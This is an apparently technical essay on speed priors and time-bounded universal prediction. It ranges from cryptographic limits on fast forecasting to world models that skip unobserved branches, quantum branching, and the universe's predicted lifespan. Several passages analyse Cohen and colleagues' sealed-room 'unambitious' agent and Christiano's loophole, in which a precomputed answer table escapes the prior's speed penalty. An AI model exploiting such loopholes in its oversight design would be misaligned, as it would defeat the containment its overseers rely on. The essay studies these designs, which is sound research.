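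The corresponding prior, Q^t, gives a string x the probability that a universal machine prints x within t steps when coin tosses supply its program. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) bounds the error of its predictions. Suppose a d-bit program can generate the data using random bits, and t is sufficiently larger than the program's running time. Coin tosses produce that program with probability about 2^(−d), so Q^t gives every string at least roughly that fraction of its true probability. Over m observations, the average gap between the predicted and true probabilities, measured as relative entropy, is then at most on the order of d/m.

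Unlike the 2016 bound for S_Kt, this bound on the total gap does not grow with log n. The condition on the source is also weaker, because a program only has to generate the data quickly, not calculate their probabilities. However, someone must choose t in advance, and the guarantee no longer holds if generating the data takes longer than t allows. S_Kt works for every polynomial time limit without anyone having to specify it.

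A strict enough fixed limit can make prediction itself fast. Filan and colleagues describe a method that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989. It covers sources whose probabilities a program can calculate within a chosen polynomial time while reading only about log n bits of its instructions. Log n bits have only polynomially many possible values, so a forecaster can consider them all. The method predicts in polynomial time, but it may fail on a source that needs slightly more time than the chosen limit.

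Hutter applied hard limits to agents that act. His agent AIXI uses a universal prior over world models to choose the actions with the highest expected reward, but it is uncomputable. Its computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. AIXItl accepts a program only if it finds a proof, within a fixed length, that the program never overestimates its reward. It then takes the action proposed by the accepted program with the highest estimate. This takes about 2^l × t steps per cycle, after a long initial search for proofs.

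AIXItl limits the computation of the programs that choose actions, but it does not remove slow world models from the mixture that defines expected reward. It therefore does not assume that the world is quick to compute.

### Prediction and one-way functions

Drawing a random string from Q^t is easy because it only requires choosing a program by coin tosses and running it for t steps. Predicting with Q^t is harder because the forecaster must consider only the programs whose output begins with the data. Whether a fast algorithm can do this depends on a central question in cryptography.

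A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since a computer can do it quickly but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Most cryptography depends on one-way functions existing, which researchers widely believe but have not proved.

Russell Impagliazzo and Levin suggested in 1990 that efficient universal prediction is possible exactly when one-way functions do not exist. They gave few details, and Hirahara and Nanashima supplied a full proof in 2023. Running a random program for t steps is a function that is easy to compute. If every such function were easy to reverse, a forecaster could find a random program that prints the data seen so far and keep running it to predict what comes next.

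A one-way function can be used to build a generator that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast algorithm can tell from coin tosses. A fast forecaster cannot predict such a string, although a short, fast program prints it. *The program is still there* (2026) shows that if one-way functions exist, there are strings of l^2 bits that a fast program of little more than l bits can print, but no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program half as long as the string. With l = 1,000, the string has a million bits, and a polynomial-time search would almost certainly find neither the program of about 1,000 bits nor any fast program of 500,000 bits. The theorem concerns large l, so these numbers only illustrate the proportions. If P = NP, which would rule out one-way functions, a polynomial-time algorithm could build the short program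 one bit at a time.

Measuring complexity is hard under the same condition. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is hard to compute for typical random strings.

The 2016 theorems show that no polynomial-time program can calculate S or S_Kt, whether or not one-way functions exist. They leave open how well other fast forecasters could predict. If one-way functions do exist, no fast forecaster can predict all efficiently generated data well.

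### Average cases and worst cases

The 2023 algorithm is fast on average. Its running time grows exponentially with the computational depth of the data, which is roughly how many bits longer the data's shortest fast description is than its shortest description of any kind. The table of chess positions may have a depth close to a million bits, which would make the algorithm useless for it. But a fast random process is very unlikely to produce very deep data, so the algorithm would be fast on most data from such processes.

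In 2025, Hirahara and Nanashima removed the restriction to average cases by making a stronger assumption, that a fast randomized algorithm can estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity for every string. That assumption would also rule out one-way functions. A single polynomial-time algorithm could then learn to predict any source that a short, fast program can run. It would predict one block of data at a time, treating the earlier data as advice available to every program.

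They also calculate how much data such a forecaster needs. In one example, the program that generates the data is 1,000 bits long, and the forecaster's probabilities must be within 0.1 of the true ones at 90 per cent of the positions. About a million observations are enough, ignoring constant factors, if the forecaster knows the total number in advance. No method, however slow, can reach this accuracy with fewer than about a hundred thousand.

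One of their results relies on no unproven assumption. They construct a family of polynomial-time algorithms that predicts the next bit, to any fixed accuracy, whenever some other polynomial-time algorithm can. Such prediction is possible exactly when a fast program can compress the data well piece by piece, using the earlier pieces to compress the next. The constant factors may make the method too slow in practice, but the result shows that the obstacle to fast prediction is the data, not a failure to find the right algorithm.

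### Learning without finding the program

A result in *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) avoids the step that cryptography makes hard. A forecaster sees an observation, such as a patient's test results, and predicts a yes-or-no label, such as whether the patient has a certain disease. An unknown program generates the observations within a known time limit, and a fixed rule from a known family determines the labels. The family must be simple, meaning that it has a low VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way.

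The forecaster draws complete sequences of observations from a time-bounded universal distribution, without first fitting them to the data. If the shortest suitable program for the true source is K bits long, no sequence is more than about 2^K × K^2 times as likely under the true source as under the universal distribution. The samples therefore give the forecaster some information about what it may observe, even though it never identifies the source.

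For a fixed d, the algorithm runs in polynomial time, provided that it can call on a routine that finds a rule in the family to fit any given set of labels. Over T predictions, its expected number of errors is at most on the order of

d × log T + d × 2^K × K^2.

The second term does not grow with T, but it can be very large. For a source of only 20 bits, 2^K × K^2 is about 420 million, so the bound is not useful until the number of predictions is well above that. Voitovych and colleagues can reduce the second term to about d × K, as in the bounds for M, but the running time then becomes exponential in T. Neither algorithm predicts the observations themselves. Predicting them with the universal distribution would again require fitting it to the data, which is hard if one-way functions exist.

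## Which computations a model can skip, and when skipping raises its weight

A speed prior gives a program more weight for taking fewer steps, regardless of how it saves them. A world model can save steps in at least five ways, including pruning a branch. The corridor example can illustrate all five. Its left door leads to a lit room, and its right door, which the agent never opens, leads to a city of a million people.

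### Five ways to take fewer steps

The simplest saving is to drop work that never affects any output.

```
weather = simulate_sky(day)
print(room_behind(door))
```

The second line never uses the weather. Deleting the first line makes the program shorter and faster without changing its prediction for either door, so even M gives the shortened program more weight. The prior already contains both programs, so nobody has to find the wasted line. But useless work isn't always on a separate line. If one loop updates every building in the city, a program may need extra code to skip the buildings that affect nothing, which would make the faster program longer.

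A program can also postpone work until it needs the result, which programmers call lazy evaluation.

```
city = later(simulate_city, day)
print(view(city) if door == right else lit_room)
```

Here "later" stores the instructions for calculating the city without carrying them out. This takes a little extra code and a few steps of bookkeeping, and the predictions for both doors stay the same. The model never calculates the city if the agent never opens the right door, but if the agent first opens it on day 100, the model must calculate a hundred days of the city's history at once.

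*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses postponement in the design of an agent that works in a sealed room with a human operator. Nothing in the room can affect the outside world until the episode ends and the door opens, so a world model can wait until then to update its simulation of the outside world. The prior penalizes the memory a model uses during an episode but not between episodes. Postponing the update therefore raises a model's weight even if the total computation stays the same.

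The third saving replaces an exact calculation with an approximation.

```
sample = simulate_people(1000)
print(1000 * noise_from(sample))
```

This program estimates the whole city's noise from a thousand residents. The extra code is short here, but good approximations of complicated systems can be long. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this point in the comments on Michael Cohen's post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), which presented an earlier version of the same agent. The laws of physics may take few bits to write down, but a fast and reasonably accurate approximation takes many more because it contains the shortcuts that someone who knew the laws would work out.

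Approximations also make errors that the agent can observe. Suppose city noise reaches the corridor, and the approximate model always runs 1,000 times faster than an exact model of equal length. Under S_Kt, the approximate model starts with 1,000 times the weight. If it assigns 90 per cent probability to each observation that the exact model predicts with certainty, it loses this lead after 66 observations.

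A program can avoid a calculation altogether by storing the answers in advance.

```
answers = {left: lit_room, right: city_view}
print(answers[door])
```

Looking up an answer takes few steps and gives the same predictions, but the program must contain the answers. A table that covers every sequence of doors over twenty days has more than a million entries for the last day alone. A short program can calculate the table instead of containing it, but that takes at least as long as calculating each answer when the agent needs it, and usually much longer. Calculating the table in advance helps only if the prior doesn't count the time this takes.

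The earlier version of Cohen's agent had this loophole because its prior penalized the running time of a world model but not that of the program that wrote the model's description. Christiano considered a correct physical model that needs at least 10^15 steps per episode. With β = 0.999, the penalty divides its weight by about e^(10^12). Another program could calculate the predictions for the first N episodes, for every possible sequence of actions and observations, and write them into the model as a table. This would add only a few bits beyond those needed to specify N. Since short programs can specify enormous numbers, the speed penalty would have no effect until N exceeded the largest number that any program of about 10^12 bits can print. Cohen accepted the objection and changed the prior.

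Pruning, finally, leaves out a branch and puts a null output in its place.

```
if door == right: print(blank, reward = 0); stop
print(room_behind(door))
```

The test makes the program longer and saves time only if the program would otherwise have calculated the city. Only the predictions for the right door become wrong, so the agent's observations don't count against the model as they do against an approximation.

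The length of the rule depends on the policy. If the agent opens the right door on Sundays, the rule must also include a way to tell the day of the week. In general, the rule must describe the agent's behaviour well enough that it never cuts off a branch the agent takes. This description could be long if the agent reacts to everything it has seen.

### What a 20-bit rule has to save

Suppose the pruning rule takes 20 bits. The saving it needs follows directly from the definitions of the priors, although the calculations below are not published results. Under S_Kt, the pruned program must be more than 2^20 times faster, or about a million times. Under Schmidhuber's prior, S, it must be more than 4^20 times faster, or about a trillion times. With a geometric penalty of β = 0.999 per step, 20 bits cost as much as

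20 × ln 2 / −ln 0.999 ≈ 13,900 steps.

A model could save this much quickly in a version of the corridor where every room depends on all the doors the agent has opened before. A model that calculates every branch works out 2 rooms for the first day, 4 for the second and 2^T for day T, for a total of 2^(T+1) − 2. A model that calculates only the branch the agent takes works out T rooms.

| Prior | Saving needed for a 20-bit rule | Days until the rule pays, at 1 step per room | Days until the rule pays, at 1,000 steps per room |
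|---|---|---|---|
| M | No saving is enough | Never | Never |
| S_Kt | A speed-up of more than 1,048,576 times | 24 | 24 |
| S | A speed-up of more than 1.1 trillion times | 45 | 45 |
| Geometric, β = 0.999 | About 13,900 steps | 13 | 4 |

Under S_Kt and S, the time needed to simulate each room doesn't matter, because these priors depend only on the ratio of the running times. The geometric penalty depends on their difference, so pruning raises a model's weight sooner in a world that takes longer to simulate.

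The number of branches matters only if they differ. Suppose what lies behind a door depends on the day but not on earlier choices. There are still over a million sequences of doors in twenty days, but only two rooms per day to calculate, so the full model takes twice as long as the pruned one. Halving the time gains the pruned model one bit under S_Kt and half a bit under S. If its pruning rule takes 20 bits, its weight therefore never exceeds the full model's, however long the agent lives. Under the geometric penalty, it does after about 13,900 days at one step per room.

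In ordinary cases, then, pruning raises a model's weight under S_Kt and S only when it removes exponentially many different branches. A single branch can be enough if it takes enough steps to simulate. If each resident of the city takes as many steps to simulate as the lit room, leaving out the city makes the model 1,000,001 times faster, which is just short of the speedup S_Kt requires to offset 20 extra bits. Pruning a slightly larger city would raise the model's weight under S_Kt, but under S the city would need more than a trillion residents.

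The saving can also build up slowly. Filan and colleagues explain that both priors eventually give more weight to the program whose running time grows more slowly. Suppose the model has one room to update on the first day, two on the second and so on, while the agent visits only one room a day. After n days the full model has made about n^2/2 updates and the pruned model has made n. The ratio passes 2^20 after about 2.1 million days, or 5,700 years. Under S, the equivalent point comes after about six billion years. Polynomial savings therefore count in the limit, but that limit is too remote to be much use for predicting what an agent would believe in practice.

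### Which actions does the prior charge for?

The calculations so far assume that the full model computes every branch, but a world model doesn't have to do this. Each world model in Cohen and colleagues' design is a Turing machine that reads actions one at a time from a separate input tape. It can read "left" and then compute the lit room. The program still contains the instructions for the right door, but the machine never runs them.

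Over twenty days, such a model calculates twenty rooms whether or not it has a pruning rule. The rule adds 20 bits, takes a few steps each day to check the door, and saves no computation. If the prior counts only the steps along the agent's actual history, adding the rule divides the model's weight by at least a million under S_Kt and at least a trillion under S. Cohen counted steps this way in 2019, when he told a commenter that only on-policy computation counts.

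The unpruned model already skips the branches nobody takes, and it would still give the right answer if the agent opened the other door. I think this is the main reason to doubt the simple argument that speed priors favour pruned models.

#### Models that compute ahead

Pruning can save time in a model that starts calculating before it knows the action. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes how a program can simulate a machine for all possible inputs in parallel. Whenever the machine reads a new input bit, the simulation splits into one branch for 0 and one for 1, which share the time equally, so after k bits each branch gets 1/2^k of the time. If the input bits are the agent's choices of door, a model that works this way needs about 2^k times as long to follow the agent's actual branch as a model that waits for each choice. A 20-bit pruning rule would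 raise the model's weight after more than 20 choices under S_Kt and more than 40 under S.

But waiting for the action saves the same time without making any predictions wrong. Pruning has an advantage only if waiting needs more code than the pruning rule, or if the prior penalizes waiting. A prior could do this by penalizing the delay between reading an action and printing the response, while penalizing preparation only slightly. A model then gets more weight if it prepares a table of answers before the action arrives.

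Cohen encountered this case while trying to close the loophole Christiano had found. He proposed penalizing preparation too, at a reduced rate per computation step, and asked how low the rate could be. With |A| possible actions per step and m steps per episode, a table for d episodes must cover |A|^(m × d) sequences of actions. With two actions, twenty steps and three episodes, that is 2^60, or about 10^18. Even with a tiny penalty per computation step, the total penalty for such a table would be too large. But if the program could somehow predict the agent's actions without penalty, it would need to prepare only three episodes, and the rate would have to be far higher to have any effect. Christiano replied that the program would also have to predict the random part of the observations, which he thought would probably be much harder than predicting the agent's actions.

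A circuit is an extreme case of computing ahead. It is a fixed network of logic gates, and its size is the number of gates, whatever inputs it receives. A commenter on Cohen's post noted that under a penalty on circuit size, a model might as well build in everything that doesn't depend on the particular input. The gates for the right door therefore count toward the circuit's size even if nobody opens that door. A circuit that returns a null output for that door can leave those gates out, so it can be smaller than the full model even though the agent's history would be the same with either.

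#### Branches that depend on chance

The world models of Cohen and colleagues read random bits from a separate tape. In one run, a model reads one sequence of bits and follows one course of events, so it has no other chance outcomes to prune. Calculating the probability of an observation can take much more work. If 30 hidden coin tosses affect what the agent sees, a direct calculation adds up the results of about a billion sequences of tosses.

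Leaving out some of these sequences saves time but changes the predicted probabilities for the action the agent takes. If the omitted sequences have a combined probability of 1 per cent, the prediction can be wrong by that much. This is an approximation in the sense above, and the evidence gradually counts against it. Omitting a branch that starts with an action nobody takes doesn't change the on-policy probabilities.

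#### Charging for the planner's questions

An agent that plans uses its world model to predict the results of many actions it will never take. In the simplest method, it predicts the reward for every possible sequence of actions in the coming episode and compares them. A participant in the discussion of Cohen's agent put the number of model evaluations at 2 to the power of the episode length. For an episode of twenty choices between two doors, that is 1,048,576 evaluations.

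None of the priors described so far penalizes a model for the computation it uses to answer these questions, but someone with limited hardware might want one that does. Suppose computing an honest answer takes 5,000 steps and returning a null output takes 10. If the model computes an honest answer for only one of the sequences and returns a null output for the rest, the total falls from 5.2 billion steps to about 10.5 million.

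Under the geometric penalty with β = 0.999, this saving is worth more than 7 million bits, so almost any pruning rule would raise the model's weight. Under S_Kt, it is worth only 9 bits, because the total number of steps is only about 500 times smaller. The planner still queries the model a million times, and each answer takes at least a few steps. A 20-bit rule therefore wouldn't raise the model's weight, even though it prunes over a million branches, and making the episode longer wouldn't help. The rule would need to let the planner skip whole groups of sequences, for example by marking everything after a right turn as empty.

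Pruning also saves a model less computation when a better planner makes fewer off-policy queries. Cohen expected a practical version of his agent to use something like Monte Carlo tree search, which examines a sample of promising action sequences instead of all of them.

### How a time cap prunes without extra code

The first version of Cohen's agent capped each model at some number of steps c per episode and multiplied the model's weight by β^c, however many steps the machine used. This kind of prior pairs every machine with every possible cap.

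Suppose a machine can simulate everything behind the doors, using 1,000 steps for an episode in the lit room and 5,000 for one in the city. If it can use up to 5,000 steps per episode, it predicts correctly behind both doors. With a cap of 1,000, it still predicts the lit room correctly, but in the city it runs out of steps and returns a null output for the rest of the episode.

Both models use the same code, so the difference in weight comes entirely from the cap:

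0.999^1,000 / 0.999^5,000 = 0.999^(−4,000) ≈ 55.

The model with the lower cap has 55 times the weight, an advantage of almost 6 bits. As long as the agent keeps opening the left door, the observations don't change these odds. This derivation holds even though the machine reads the action first and never simulates the city during the agent's life. The higher cap lowers a model's weight because it allows for an episode that would take 5,000 steps, whether or not that episode happens.

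The size of the effect depends on β. The lower cap gains a factor of only about 1.5 with β = 0.9999, but almost 3 × 10^17, or 58 bits, with β = 0.99.

A cap prunes branches because they are slow to simulate, not because the agent avoids them. If the corridor had a third door leading to a broom cupboard that took 900 steps to simulate, the model with a cap of 1,000 would predict the cupboard correctly even if nobody ever opened the door. If a cap removes a slow branch that the agent does take, the model makes a wrong prediction. For example, if an episode in the lit room needed 1,200 steps, the evidence would rule out the cap of 1,000. The same machine with a cap of 1,200 would replace it, with about 82 per cent of the old model's original weight, and would also predict every other branch that fits into 1,200 steps.

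The null output has an advantage over better stand-ins because the machine needs no code to produce it. A fast approximation of the city might also fit into 1,000 steps, but its extra code would lower the model's weight, and the agent's observations would never make up for that loss. In a prior without caps, a program would have to contain its own limit. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* constructs such a program by adding wrapper code that stops the algorithm at a time limit, plus the bits that encode that limit. Writing 1,000 in binary takes 10 bits, already more than the 6 bits that the lower cap gains in the example.

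The mixture has the same tendency as the MAP model here. Among caps of at least 1,000 steps for this machine, those of at least 5,000 have 1.8 per cent of the weight. A forecaster who averaged over these caps would therefore give a probability of about 98 per cent to the null output behind the right door. Other machines in the mixture could change that figure.

A penalty that grows more slowly weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Schmidhuber's algorithm GUESS also draws a time limit before it runs a program. In the version that *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) describes, the output is empty if the program hasn't halted by then. Suppose a prior for world models used such a limit for each episode, allowing only powers of two and halving the weight with each doubling. The lit room would need a limit of at least 1,024 steps, and the city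 at least 8,192. The lower limit would have 8 times the weight of the higher one, compared with 55 times in the example above. Of the total weight on limits long enough for the lit room, seven eighths would still be on limits too short for the city.

The published version of the agent caps memory instead of time. If the lit room needs 1,000 memory cells and the city 5,000, the factor at β = 0.999 is again 55. But when a computation in this design would move the tape head past the end of the limited tape, the head stays where it is and the machine keeps running with whatever it has written there. A branch that doesn't fit on the tape may therefore produce any output, including a high reward.

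## Skipping the parts of the universe nobody observes

The agent in the corridor affects what it sees by choosing a door, but an astronomer looking at distant galaxies has almost no effect on what she sees. The program that predicts her observations may simulate the whole universe, and it can save time by leaving out the parts that never affect those observations.

### A photon that nobody will see again

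Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, gives the example of a photon sent towards one of the voids between clusters of galaxies. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the photon eventually gets too far away for anything that happens to it to affect the sender. Does the photon still exist after that?

Suppose program Keep applies the laws of physics everywhere. Program Delete contains the same laws plus a rule that removes everything beyond the sender's horizon, where nothing can reach the sender. Both predict the sender's observations correctly. If the deletion rule adds 20 bits to the program, Keep has about a million times the weight of Delete under the universal prior, M, and no observation will change that ratio.

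Yudkowsky concludes that belief in the photon needs no separate evidence. We accept general laws because they are simple and have passed many tests, and these laws imply that the photon continues to exist. He calls things like this photon the "implied invisible". A monster that eats the photon would be an "additional invisible", because it requires an extra law or event that no evidence supports. Schmidhuber reasons similarly about gravity. Nobody can check whether apples fall on planets in other galaxies, but a theory with a separate law for those apples would be more complicated.

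Yudkowsky adds that extra galaxies don't lengthen the program under M, because the same equations describe them. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, finds that they add a little length. Predicting an observer's observations takes one program to simulate the universe and a second to pick out her observations, so Hutter adds the lengths of both. He estimates that it takes about 75 bits to single out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 bits for the Earth among the planets and 33 bits for one person among seven billion. Doubling the number of stars would add one bit. The extra length doesn't help Delete, because Delete and the program it is compared with both have to find the same observer.

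### How large the unseen part must be

A speed prior also penalizes the time that Keep spends simulating the photon. Under S_Kt and Schmidhuber's prior, S, this hardly matters for a single photon, because leaving out one of roughly 10^80 particles speeds the program up by a negligible proportion. Deletion gives a program a net advantage only if the rule removes almost everything the program would otherwise simulate.

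For a 20-bit rule, the unseen region has to take about a million times as long to simulate as the visible one under S_Kt, and about a trillion times as long under S. If simulation time is proportional to volume, we can convert these ratios into widths.

| Length of the deletion rule | Deletion pays under S_Kt if the universe is wider than its visible part by a factor of | The same factor under S |
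|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 102 | 10,300 |
| 40 bits | 10,300 | 107 million |
| 100 bits | 11 billion | 10^20 |

According to Hutter, models of cosmic inflation imply that the whole universe is vastly larger than the part we can see. A factor of 102 is therefore not far-fetched, but nobody can measure the true factor. Under the geometric penalty with β = 0.999, a model that deletes even a single photon gets more weight than Keep once Keep would have updated that photon about 13,900 times.

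Twenty bits may be too few for the rule, because the horizon depends on where the observer is, and by Hutter's figures her location takes 111 bits. Delete can avoid storing the location twice by using the same bits to find her observations and to draw the horizon. But then it can't simulate the universe first and look for the observer afterwards.

A program can also save the time without any deletion rule by working backwards from each observation and calculating only the earlier events that could have affected it. It applies the same laws as Keep but never calculates the photon's later path, just as lazy evaluation never calculates the city behind an unopened door. Giving fast programs a high weight therefore doesn't necessarily give a high weight to a law that makes photons vanish.

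### From running time to existence

All of these programs print the same observations. We can infer something about the photon from their weights only if we assume that a thing exists if and only if the right program computes it.

*A note on the description complexity of physical theories* avoids this assumption by measuring a theory's complexity by the shortest program that makes the same predictions. Two equivalent formulations of mechanics then have the same complexity, and claims that nobody could ever test are not assigned a prior probability. On this view, M implies nothing about the photon that a speed prior could reverse.

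But some decisions depend on untestable facts. Yudkowsky imagines a spaceship that leaves to found a colony beyond the horizon. Whether the colony is worth paying for depends on whether the colonists go on living after their last signal. In *The Fabric of Real Things*, he treats the claim that the ship continues to exist as true but untestable. Someone who took Delete literally would have to disagree and would have no reason to pay for the colony.

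Whether that is a reason to give up the speed prior or the colonists depends on why one uses the prior. Schmidhuber's argument assumes a real computer with limited resources, whose owner might well stop simulating what no inhabitant can see. Deletion is then a hypothesis about how this computer works. If we don't assume such a computer, running time is only a property of our description of the universe. Hutter holds that computational difficulty affects how useful a theory is but not whether it is a theory of everything. His example is quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electric charge, which is extremely hard to calculate with but still describes all electrical, magnetic and chemical processes.

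Another reason to distrust the reversal is that the universe has repeatedly turned out to be larger than people thought. If each galaxy takes equally long to simulate, a universe with a hundred billion galaxies has an initial disadvantage of about 37 bits under S_Kt against a universe with one. Telescopes supply far more evidence than that, so a forecaster who used S_Kt would have come to accept the galaxies. Because no such evidence can arrive from beyond the horizon, the size penalty would decide what the forecaster believes about that region, and observation couldn't correct it.

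The penalty also applies inside the horizon. A commenter in *It's the program length that matters not it's time or memory performance* expects a time-penalized prior to strongly favour low-fidelity simulations. In the extreme case, the program would simulate an observer's brain in detail and only approximate everything else. Crudely approximating nearby things can produce errors that the observer notices, unlike deleting what lies beyond the horizon.

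### Quantum branches that still interfere

Quantum mechanics offers much larger savings. It gives each possible course of events an amplitude, a number that can be positive, negative or complex. When several courses lead to the same outcome, their amplitudes add, and the outcome's probability is the squared size of the total. Amplitudes with opposite signs can cancel, which physicists call interference.

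In a simple interferometer, a half-silvered mirror gives a photon two routes, each with amplitude 1/√2, and a second one recombines them. The amplitudes from the two routes add at detector A (1/2 + 1/2 = 1) and cancel at detector B (1/2 − 1/2 = 0), so every photon arrives at A.

A program that drops one of the routes after the first mirror predicts that half of the photons will arrive at B. Each photon that arrives at A therefore halves the program's weight relative to the full program's. Dropping one of two routes at most doubles the program's weight under S_Kt or S, so it has lost its advantage after two photons, and 20 photons divide its relative weight by about a million.

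Now suppose a device records which route the photon took. The two courses of events end with different records, so their amplitudes no longer add, and the photon arrives at A or B with equal probability. A program that follows only the recorded route predicts the same probabilities, so it can drop the other branch without making a mistake.

In ordinary measurements, air molecules and light carry away countless records of the result, a process called decoherence. The branches could interfere again only if something reversed all those records, so a program that drops the unobserved branches is very unlikely to make wrong predictions. The risk grows as experimenters learn to keep larger systems from leaving such records.

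### The price of following every outcome

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics holds that every outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch. If each measurement has two possible outcomes, a program that follows every branch doubles its work with each measurement. A program that follows one branch makes only one update per measurement, but it has to contain the outcomes or calculate them in some other way.

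The two programs are about equally long, except that the one-branch program may need a rule for discarding the other branches. The one-branch program needs n extra bits to specify its branch, but the other program also needs n bits to specify whose observations to print, because it must choose one branch out of 2^n. Yudkowsky applies his argument about invisible things to this case in *Decoherence is Simple*, where he says that the other worlds follow from the equations, while a law that removes them has to be added. If that law takes 20 bits, M gives the program with all the branches about a million times more weight.

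The time penalty quickly reverses this. As in the corridor, the time saved outweighs the added length of a 20-bit rule after 24 measurements under S_Kt and after 45 under S. After 100 measurements, the one-branch program is about 2.5 × 10^28 times faster. Under S_Kt, the time saved would outweigh even a 1,000-bit rule after roughly a thousand measurements. By contrast, deleting the photon and everything else beyond the horizon saves enough time to outweigh the added rule only if the universe is large enough.

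As with the photon, a program may not need the rule. If it reads the n location bits one at a time, as the measurements happen, it can simulate only the chosen branch. The exponential saving also depends on the reference machine. A quantum computer could simulate all the branches in about n steps, so a speed prior that counted steps on such a machine would barely favor programs that drop the unobserved ones.

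*Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?*, a forum post, argues from the time penalty and our own existence. A computer could simulate a person with a device that generates random bits, replacing each simulation at every step with two, one for each value of the bit. After 30 steps it would be running more than a billion simulations, and each further step would take twice as long as the last. If later computing steps have less weight, the simulated person should expect to find herself near the beginning. We have lived through far more than 30 random events, so the post counts our existence as evidence that no program computes all the branches.

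The number of copies also doubles with each split, so whether their total weight falls depends on the penalty. Step N happens after about 2^N units of computing time. Under the quadratic penalty suggested in the post, each unit at that point has a weight of about 2^(−2N), so the 2^N copies together have a weight of about 2^(−N). A penalty inversely proportional to time would keep the total constant, but then the weights of all the steps would add up to infinity.

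The author considers pilot-wave theory, in which particles have definite positions, as a way to get a single history. But the theory adds these positions to the full quantum state without removing any branches, so a program that simulated it faithfully would still need exponential time.

Schmidhuber can drop branches from a program without denying that they exist. In his view, different programs compute histories that are identical up to some point and then diverge, so the world never really splits. FAST runs all of these programs, and he expects our history to be one that a short, fast program computes. Yet his 2003 paper also says that Everett's many worlds, though mostly unobservable, make the theory simpler and therefore more acceptable. That argument depends on program length, and S can reverse it because S also takes computing time into account.

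### How long the universe will last

Schmidhuber derives several physical predictions from the assumption that S, or a similar prior, governs which universe we live in. One is that the probability of our universe lasting 2^n times longer than it has so far is at most 2^(−n). For a 14-billion-year-old universe, the chance of lasting another 14 trillion years or so would be at most about one in a thousand.

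This follows because each phase of FAST has half the weight of the one before, provided that each year of history takes about equally long to compute. If total computing time grew as the square of the universe's age, doubling the age would take two more phases, and the probability would be at most a quarter. If the universe's program followed every quantum branch, this limit would halve with each new binary measurement.

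The same calculation would have failed badly in the past. Made when the universe was one second old, it would have given a probability of less than 2^(−58) that the universe would reach its present age. Schmidhuber could answer that no observers existed then, and that we should consider only universes that last long enough to contain us. He also makes an exception for universes whose early states are much harder to compute than later ones. But the universe has aged by only a few thousandths of one per cent since humans appeared a few hundred thousand years ago, so human experience hardly tests the prediction.

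### Whether nature's randomness is pseudorandom

Schmidhuber also predicts that all apparent randomness comes from a fast pseudo-random generator. The decay times of separate neutrons would then follow a hidden pattern, and so would measurements on entangled particles, which are correlated even when the particles are far apart. He suggests that few people have looked for such patterns. He adds that probabilistic algorithms that rely on truly random inputs from the environment won't scale well.

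This prediction depends more on S's double penalty for length than on its penalty for time. Suppose that 100 neutrons each decay early or late with equal probability. There are 2^100 possible records, and S gives a typical one a weight of about 2^(−200), so their combined weight is only about 2^(−100). Programs of 40 bits can have a combined weight of up to about 2^(−40). If we ignore differences in running time, S therefore strongly favours a short generator before anyone observes a neutron. S_Kt lacks this strong preference because it penalizes length only once.

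Bell's theorem limits which kinds of generator could work. Two distant laboratories each receive one of two entangled particles, and each randomly chooses one of two measurements. They win a round if their results agree, unless both chose the second measurement, in which case they win if the results differ. If each particle carries predetermined results and no signal passes between the laboratories, the laboratories can win at most 75 per cent of the rounds on average. Quantum mechanics allows about 85 per cent, and experiments have exceeded the 75 per cent limit. Separate generators inside the particles therefore cannot explain the results.

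In his *Book Review* of Stephen Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses this result against a similar proposal. Wolfram explains entanglement with "long-range threads" that connect distant particles in a deterministic network. Aaronson argues that such a model cannot agree with both special relativity and the Bell experiments. In relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which laboratory measured first, but a program that sends one result along a thread must compute one measurement before the other.

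Schmidhuber has at least two replies. First, he already expects the hidden pattern to be nonlocal, and on the single machine that defines S, two distant particles can share a generator with almost no extra computation. Second, the machine can compute the measurements in a fixed order as long as no inhabitant can detect that order. These replies would, however, undermine his suggestion that the universe might run on many simple processors that communicate only with their neighbours.

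The other reply is superdeterminism, which the physicist Gerard 't Hooft discusses in *The Cellular Automaton Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2014). If deterministic laws also govern the experimenters, their choices of measurement need not be independent of the particles, and the 75 per cent limit no longer follows. In Schmidhuber's universe, one program determines both the choices and the particles. But that program would have to produce the right correlations whether the experimenters chose by coin toss, computer or the light of distant stars, and it is hard to see how a short program would do that.

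### Whether quantum computers will scale

The prediction that large-scale quantum computers won't work well is riskier. Schmidhuber based it in 2003 on the exponentially growing resources they would require. In his lecture for Serious Science, he accepts that two kinds of quantum computer may work well: those that simulate quantum systems, and adiabatic ones, which slowly change a physical system until it settles into an answer. He still expects universal quantum computers that break codes to fail. Exempting the simulators doesn't fit his reasoning well, because nobody knows how to simulate large quantum systems in general on an ordinary computer without exponential time.

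Breaking a common type of encryption requires factoring a 2,048-bit number, which would take an ordinary computer roughly 2^112 steps with known methods. If a quantum computer in our universe did this, the program that simulates the universe would have to produce the factors too. Adding a law that made the quantum computer fail would raise the program's weight if the law took fewer than 112 bits to specify under S_Kt, or fewer than 56 under S.

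A single correct answer could provide evidence that far outweighs the initial penalty. A fast program that couldn't calculate the factors would have to guess a prime of about 1,000 bits, unless it copied the answer from its earlier simulation of whoever chose the primes.

In 2024, Google's quantum computing group reported storing one error-corrected qubit in 101 physical qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. Each increase in the size of the code cut the error rate by slightly more than half, which counts against the idea that errors must overwhelm larger machines. But an ordinary computer can simulate such storage fairly easily, so the result hardly lowers the weight of a fast program.

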